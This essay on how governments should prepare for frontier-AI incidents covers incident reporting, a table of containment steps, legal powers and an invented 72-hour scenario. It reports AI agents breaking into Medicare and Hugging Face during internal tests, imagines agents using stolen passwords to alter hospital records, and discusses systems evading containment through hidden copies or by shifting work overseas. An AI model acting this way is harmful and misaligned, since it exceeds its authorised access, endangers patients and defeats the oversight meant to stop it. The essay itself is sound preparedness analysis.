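The minister in charge will need someone to explain what the model is doing. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that experts diagnose the problem and accountable officials decide what to do about it. The developer will have the evidence first, but it has a commercial interest in a reassuring explanation, so an independent evaluator should check its account. The experts' report should include their doubts and disagreements, even if this makes it harder to read.

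Xiyue's proposal is a blog post that Xiyue calls early-stage, and nobody has tested it. But the Hugging Face attack supports this part of it, because even after investigators learned whose agents were involved, they still disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do.

Wilkinson and colleagues would make national AI safety institutes the technical authorities in a crisis. The institutes already have agreements with developers that give them access other agencies lack. However, a developer might share less with an institute that could also order it to withdraw a model. A safer plan would have the institute diagnose the problem and the minister give the orders.

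### How the government finds out

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a frontier model, developers write a "national security case" that sets out specific claims about the model's safety and the evidence for them. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims.

For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then finds the model helping someone attack an electricity substation, it has to notify the government within 24 hours. Its staff don't have to predict how serious the attack might become. A developer could avoid some reports by claiming very little, so Ortega suggests that officials review the document before the model's release.

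Ortega justifies the deadline by analogy with other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism. These rules are good evidence that a company can report a known problem quickly, but weaker evidence that an AI developer will know about one, since OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion. Ortega also leaves out open-weight models and models used only inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare and Hugging Face during internal tests, so a national plan needs to cover testing too.

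People outside the company may notice the harm first. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and found that reports about pesticides come from farm workers, doctors and poison control centres, among others. If its staff thought to ask, a poison control centre might notice before the developer that several patients had followed the same chatbot's advice.

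Wei and Heim also found that a reporting system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to report. NASA collects voluntary safety reports for American aviation, and people trust it partly because it doesn't regulate airlines. Similarly, an AI safety institute could take confidential warnings from engineers while a regulator handled the compulsory reports.

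Incident reports are of little use if nobody knows how to respond to them. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that California and New York now require these reports, but no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The plan should also list people to call at each major developer, cloud company and safety institute. Ortega suggests named contacts and 24-hour phone lines. Grundy and Sadler want developers and data-centre operators to join the forums where the Australian government already meets infrastructure companies, so that they know each other before a crisis. The contacts must be able to withdraw a model or isolate a server themselves, or immediately reach someone who can. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to a public inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the national cyber coordinator.

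### Ways to contain a model

The options below run roughly from least to most disruptive. The times are rough estimates, except the one for the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer, reseller or host | Minutes, once someone identifies the account | The customer's other work on that account |
| Restrict a feature | Developer, or a software firm in its own product | Minutes to hours | Harmless uses of the feature |
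| Undo an update | Developer | Hours, if the old version is ready | Products that need the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, or resellers for their own customers | About three and a half hours for Fable 5 | Every product that can't switch to another model |
| Isolate servers | Host | Minutes if it knows which ones, possibly days if not | Other customers' work on those servers |
| Disconnect a data centre | Its operator or telecoms companies | Minutes to hours | Every tenant's online services |
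| Cut the power | Landlord, or the utility and whoever controls the generators | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building |

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre. The next includes shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most severe includes shutting down power supplies and production across a wide area. Each step up needs approval from a higher level of government. He expects that an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre will usually have spread to many, so officials may have to jump from a very limited measure to a very broad one.

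He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If AI agents are reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, an automatic "circuit breaker" can disconnect them until staff fix the problem. If a system is working against the people trying to control it, he wants officials to authorise each measure and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone, because a hidden copy of the system could restart as soon as they relaxed the controls. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if the system has gained control of enough resources before anyone notices.

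Gruetzemacher bases his circuit breaker for AI on stock-market trading halts, emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors and Cold War theories of escalation. These precedents are good reasons to install a circuit breaker before it is needed. They are less helpful for judging the consequences of using it, because a patient may not be able to wait for a diagnostic tool the way an investor can wait for the market to reopen. He also wants the circuit breaker to disconnect the AI system by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That would be sensible for a dangerous agent, but an attacker could exploit it to switch off a model that hospitals need.

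### Who may give the order

Developers can usually suspend accounts and restrict features under their own contracts, and the plan should encourage them to do so without waiting for a minister. An order to withdraw a model or isolate servers should need a minister's approval. Cutting the power to a data centre should also need the head of government's approval, because it would affect many people who have nothing to do with the model.

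The law also has to allow the order. An Australian minister can't order any of these steps under Part 3A of the SOCI Act unless the incident has affected, or is likely to affect, critical infrastructure. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to make AI companies share information and to restrict public access to their models, according to TIME. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the think tank's report, quotes its claim that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

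This is too strong as a description of the law, because emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could probably do both. But no government is known to have used them. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might end up "scrambling to find levers" in decades-old laws. A specific power over AI would leave lawyers with much less to work out during an emergency.

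The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that American officials should already have legal authority to shut down a dangerous system when a crisis begins. It also calls for draft legislation that Congress could pass once the political mood changed. A draft would be much less useful in an emergency than existing authority, because Congress would still have to vote on it while the model was running.

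### Bringing in other governments

If the developer is abroad and won't cooperate, the minister may need help from the government that has power over it. Grundy and Sadler want Australia's defence and foreign affairs departments to set up practical lines of communication for such cases, especially with the United States.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose much more: joint teams of experts from allied countries, draft agreements that governments could adopt quickly, and direct channels between senior officials, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Their precedent for the draft agreements is an American-led plan to reduce the use of a group of cooling gases, which was fully drafted years before countries agreed to it in 2016.

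Their evidence comes from interviews and from case studies of the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. During the pandemic, arguments about the virus's origin made cooperation harder, so they want countries to investigate an AI crisis together and announce the cause jointly. Xiyue would contact the other country's experts privately before blaming anyone in public.

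The case studies are a good reason to set up these contacts early. They are a weaker guide to the first few hours of a crisis, because the Chatham House paper is mainly about the lasting international rules that might follow one. None of the three cases involved a government that needed a foreign company to switch off a popular product overnight.

It is also unclear who would declare an international AI emergency, a question raised in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. Wilkinson and colleagues don't think any existing international institution is well suited to managing such an emergency.

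### Keeping hospitals and banks running

Withdrawing a model can create a second emergency. Suppose a hospital receives 400 scans a day and its staff can read only 250 without AI. After three days without the model, it would have 450 unread scans. It could send the urgent ones to another hospital, unless that hospital relied on the same model.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a similar danger for computer security. Defenders increasingly use frontier AI to protect networks, and the Fable 5 order showed that the American government can take a model away from them. For example, a British bank could lose its best defensive tool during an attack because of an American order.

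A crisis plan should therefore require hospitals, banks and similar services to know which of their tools depend on which model, and what they would use instead. They could test the substitute by switching the model off for a quiet afternoon. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparation also makes containment more likely, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope.

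### Seventy-two hours of an invented incident

Suppose hundreds of Australian clinics use an American developer's AI agent to book hospital appointments. The model behind it runs on a cloud company's servers in Sydney. After an update, some copies of the agent start using stolen staff passwords to get into hospital systems and change records to finish their bookings. The first hospital notices at 2 am on a Saturday. Below, "the Minister" means the minister responsible for the SOCI Act.

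| Hour | What happens | Decision and decision-maker | Legal power or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A Melbourne hospital finds false entries in its patient records | The hospital's duty manager disconnects the booking system, saves the logs and reports the attack | No special power needed |
| 4 | Two more hospitals report the same problem | A duty official at the National Emergency Management Agency calls a meeting | The official can't make the developer attend |
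| 6 | The developer joins and blames stolen customer accounts | The developer suspends 40 accounts | Its contracts allow this |
| 10 | Agents on other accounts have reached 11 hospitals | The Minister authorises information gathering, and the Secretary of Home Affairs demands the cloud company's records | Section 35AK |
| 14 | The records show that the attacks began with the update | The Minister asks the developer to undo it, but the developer wants to run tests until Monday | A request, which the developer can refuse |
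| 16 | The cloud company won't isolate the servers without an order | The Minister orders it to | Section 35AQ, relying on the untested sector-asset route |
| 18 | The developer's software moves the work to American servers | The Minister orders the developer to withdraw the update | Section 35AQ may not cover the developer, and enforcement abroad is difficult |
| 20 | The developer disputes the order | The Foreign Minister asks Washington for help | No American law clearly fits |
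| 24 | Clinics are still using the agent | The Prime Minister asks them to stop | The government can't direct all the clinics as a class |
| 30 | The American government has called the developer | The developer withdraws the update worldwide | Voluntary |
| 40 | One hospital can't remove programs the agents left behind | The hospital asks the Australian Signals Directorate to remove them | None needed with the hospital's consent, or section 35AX if it refused help |
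| 60 | The developer wants to offer the old version | The Minister asks the AI Safety Institute to test it first | The institute needs the developer's cooperation |
| 72 | The old version passes, and the hospitals are working normally | The Minister revokes the authorisations and starts a review | The Minister must revoke an authorisation that is no longer necessary |

The Minister would have had a weak case for using Part 3A at hour 0, when only one hospital was affected. By hour 10, with 11 hospitals affected and the number rising, the Minister would have a much better argument that the incident threatens the country's social stability. State health officials could tell the hospitals to disconnect, but if those officials have no power over the cloud company, existing law doesn't provide an effective response.

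The attacks continue for 16 hours after the government learns their cause. The Minister loses two of those hours because the cloud company wants a legal order, and two more because isolating the Sydney servers fails when the developer's software moves the work overseas. An exercise with the developer could have revealed this beforehand. For the other 12 hours, the main problem is that the Minister has no reliable way to compel the developer.

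This case also needs a faster timetable than Xiyue suggests. Xiyue puts most of the officials' decisions in the second day and public communication in the third, although the periods are meant to overlap. Here the Minister has to use legal powers on the first afternoon, and the clinics need a public warning before the second day begins. The slower timetable would have been reasonable if the update had caused only a few wrong appointments.

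### Ending the emergency

An emergency order should have a fixed end date, and the government should have to justify any extension. But the model shouldn't automatically go back on sale when the order ends. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until tests are complete. In the invented incident, the clinics could first use the agent to suggest appointments, and staff would confirm each one.

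Ortega wants a government agency to be able to examine the model and the developer's documents after an incident, and then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The precedent is American nuclear regulation, where the regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Under Ortega's proposal, the same agency would receive reports, coordinate containment and impose the improvements. Wei and Heim's findings suggest that this could make developers less candid. They don't favour combining or separating the roles in every case, but they describe how the National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents without regulating the companies involved, which makes the companies more willing to take part. A separate investigator would be especially useful after an AI incident, because the minister's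 decisions may need investigating too.

### Abuse, secrecy and unnecessary shutdowns

A government could use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes, as some suspected of the Fable 5 order. Wilkinson and colleagues say crisis powers need public scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency.

The law could require the minister to give the company written reasons within 24 hours and to explain why the order did not cover a rival's model with the same weakness. The order could lapse after a week unless a judge, who could examine any secret evidence, approved an extension. A determined government could still use a pretext to keep a company's product off the market for a week, but it would struggle to do so for months.

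Another objection is that a shutdown comes too late and does too much damage. Kairinos, whom TechRound quotes on the proposed British shutdown power, argues that if a system has to be switched off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs. This is often true and a good argument for better monitoring. But people will sometimes miss the signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, and then a government will need a way to limit the harm. The law should require the minister to use the least disruptive measure likely to work, and to ask hospitals and other essential services what they would lose.

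Even a careful minister may act on a false alarm. The mistake would do less harm if the first order lasted only a few hours and the developer kept the model ready to restart. Compensating businesses would be fair and would discourage careless orders. It could also discourage necessary ones, so the money should come from a central fund rather than the minister's department.

Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret, because describing how an agent entered a hospital could help someone repeat the attack. Xiyue would tell the public whether the model is suspended, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, and give technical details only to people who need them. Officials would have to justify each secret by identifying a specific risk, and someone would review the decision later. Australian law is less open, because even the existence of an authorisation can be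 protected information. Hiding an order to withdraw a popular chatbot would be pointless, because millions of users would notice it was gone.

### Rehearsing the plan

Officials can't rely on a plan they have never practised. Before the Second World War, Britain kept a "War Book" that told each department what to do if war began. Despite years of preparation, it was a mistake to expect officials who hadn't seen the book to put it into effect. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* draws this lesson from the memoirs of a civil servant who worked on the book.

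RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as the senior committee that advises the American president on national security. In each exercise, they face a crisis caused by advances in AI and recommend a response. Chatham House has also run scenario exercises, and Wilkinson and colleagues report that these led participants to consider the wider consequences of their choices.

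Exercises like these test political judgement, but they can't show whether a cloud company could find the right servers at 3 am, or whether a developer could withdraw a model without the developer's own software restarting it elsewhere. There appear to be no published results from a national exercise that measured either. Grundy and Sadler want Australia's national exercises to include an AI incident that spreads across several sectors. The organisers could ask a developer to withdraw a test model during the exercise, time the withdrawal, and check whether any copies were still running.
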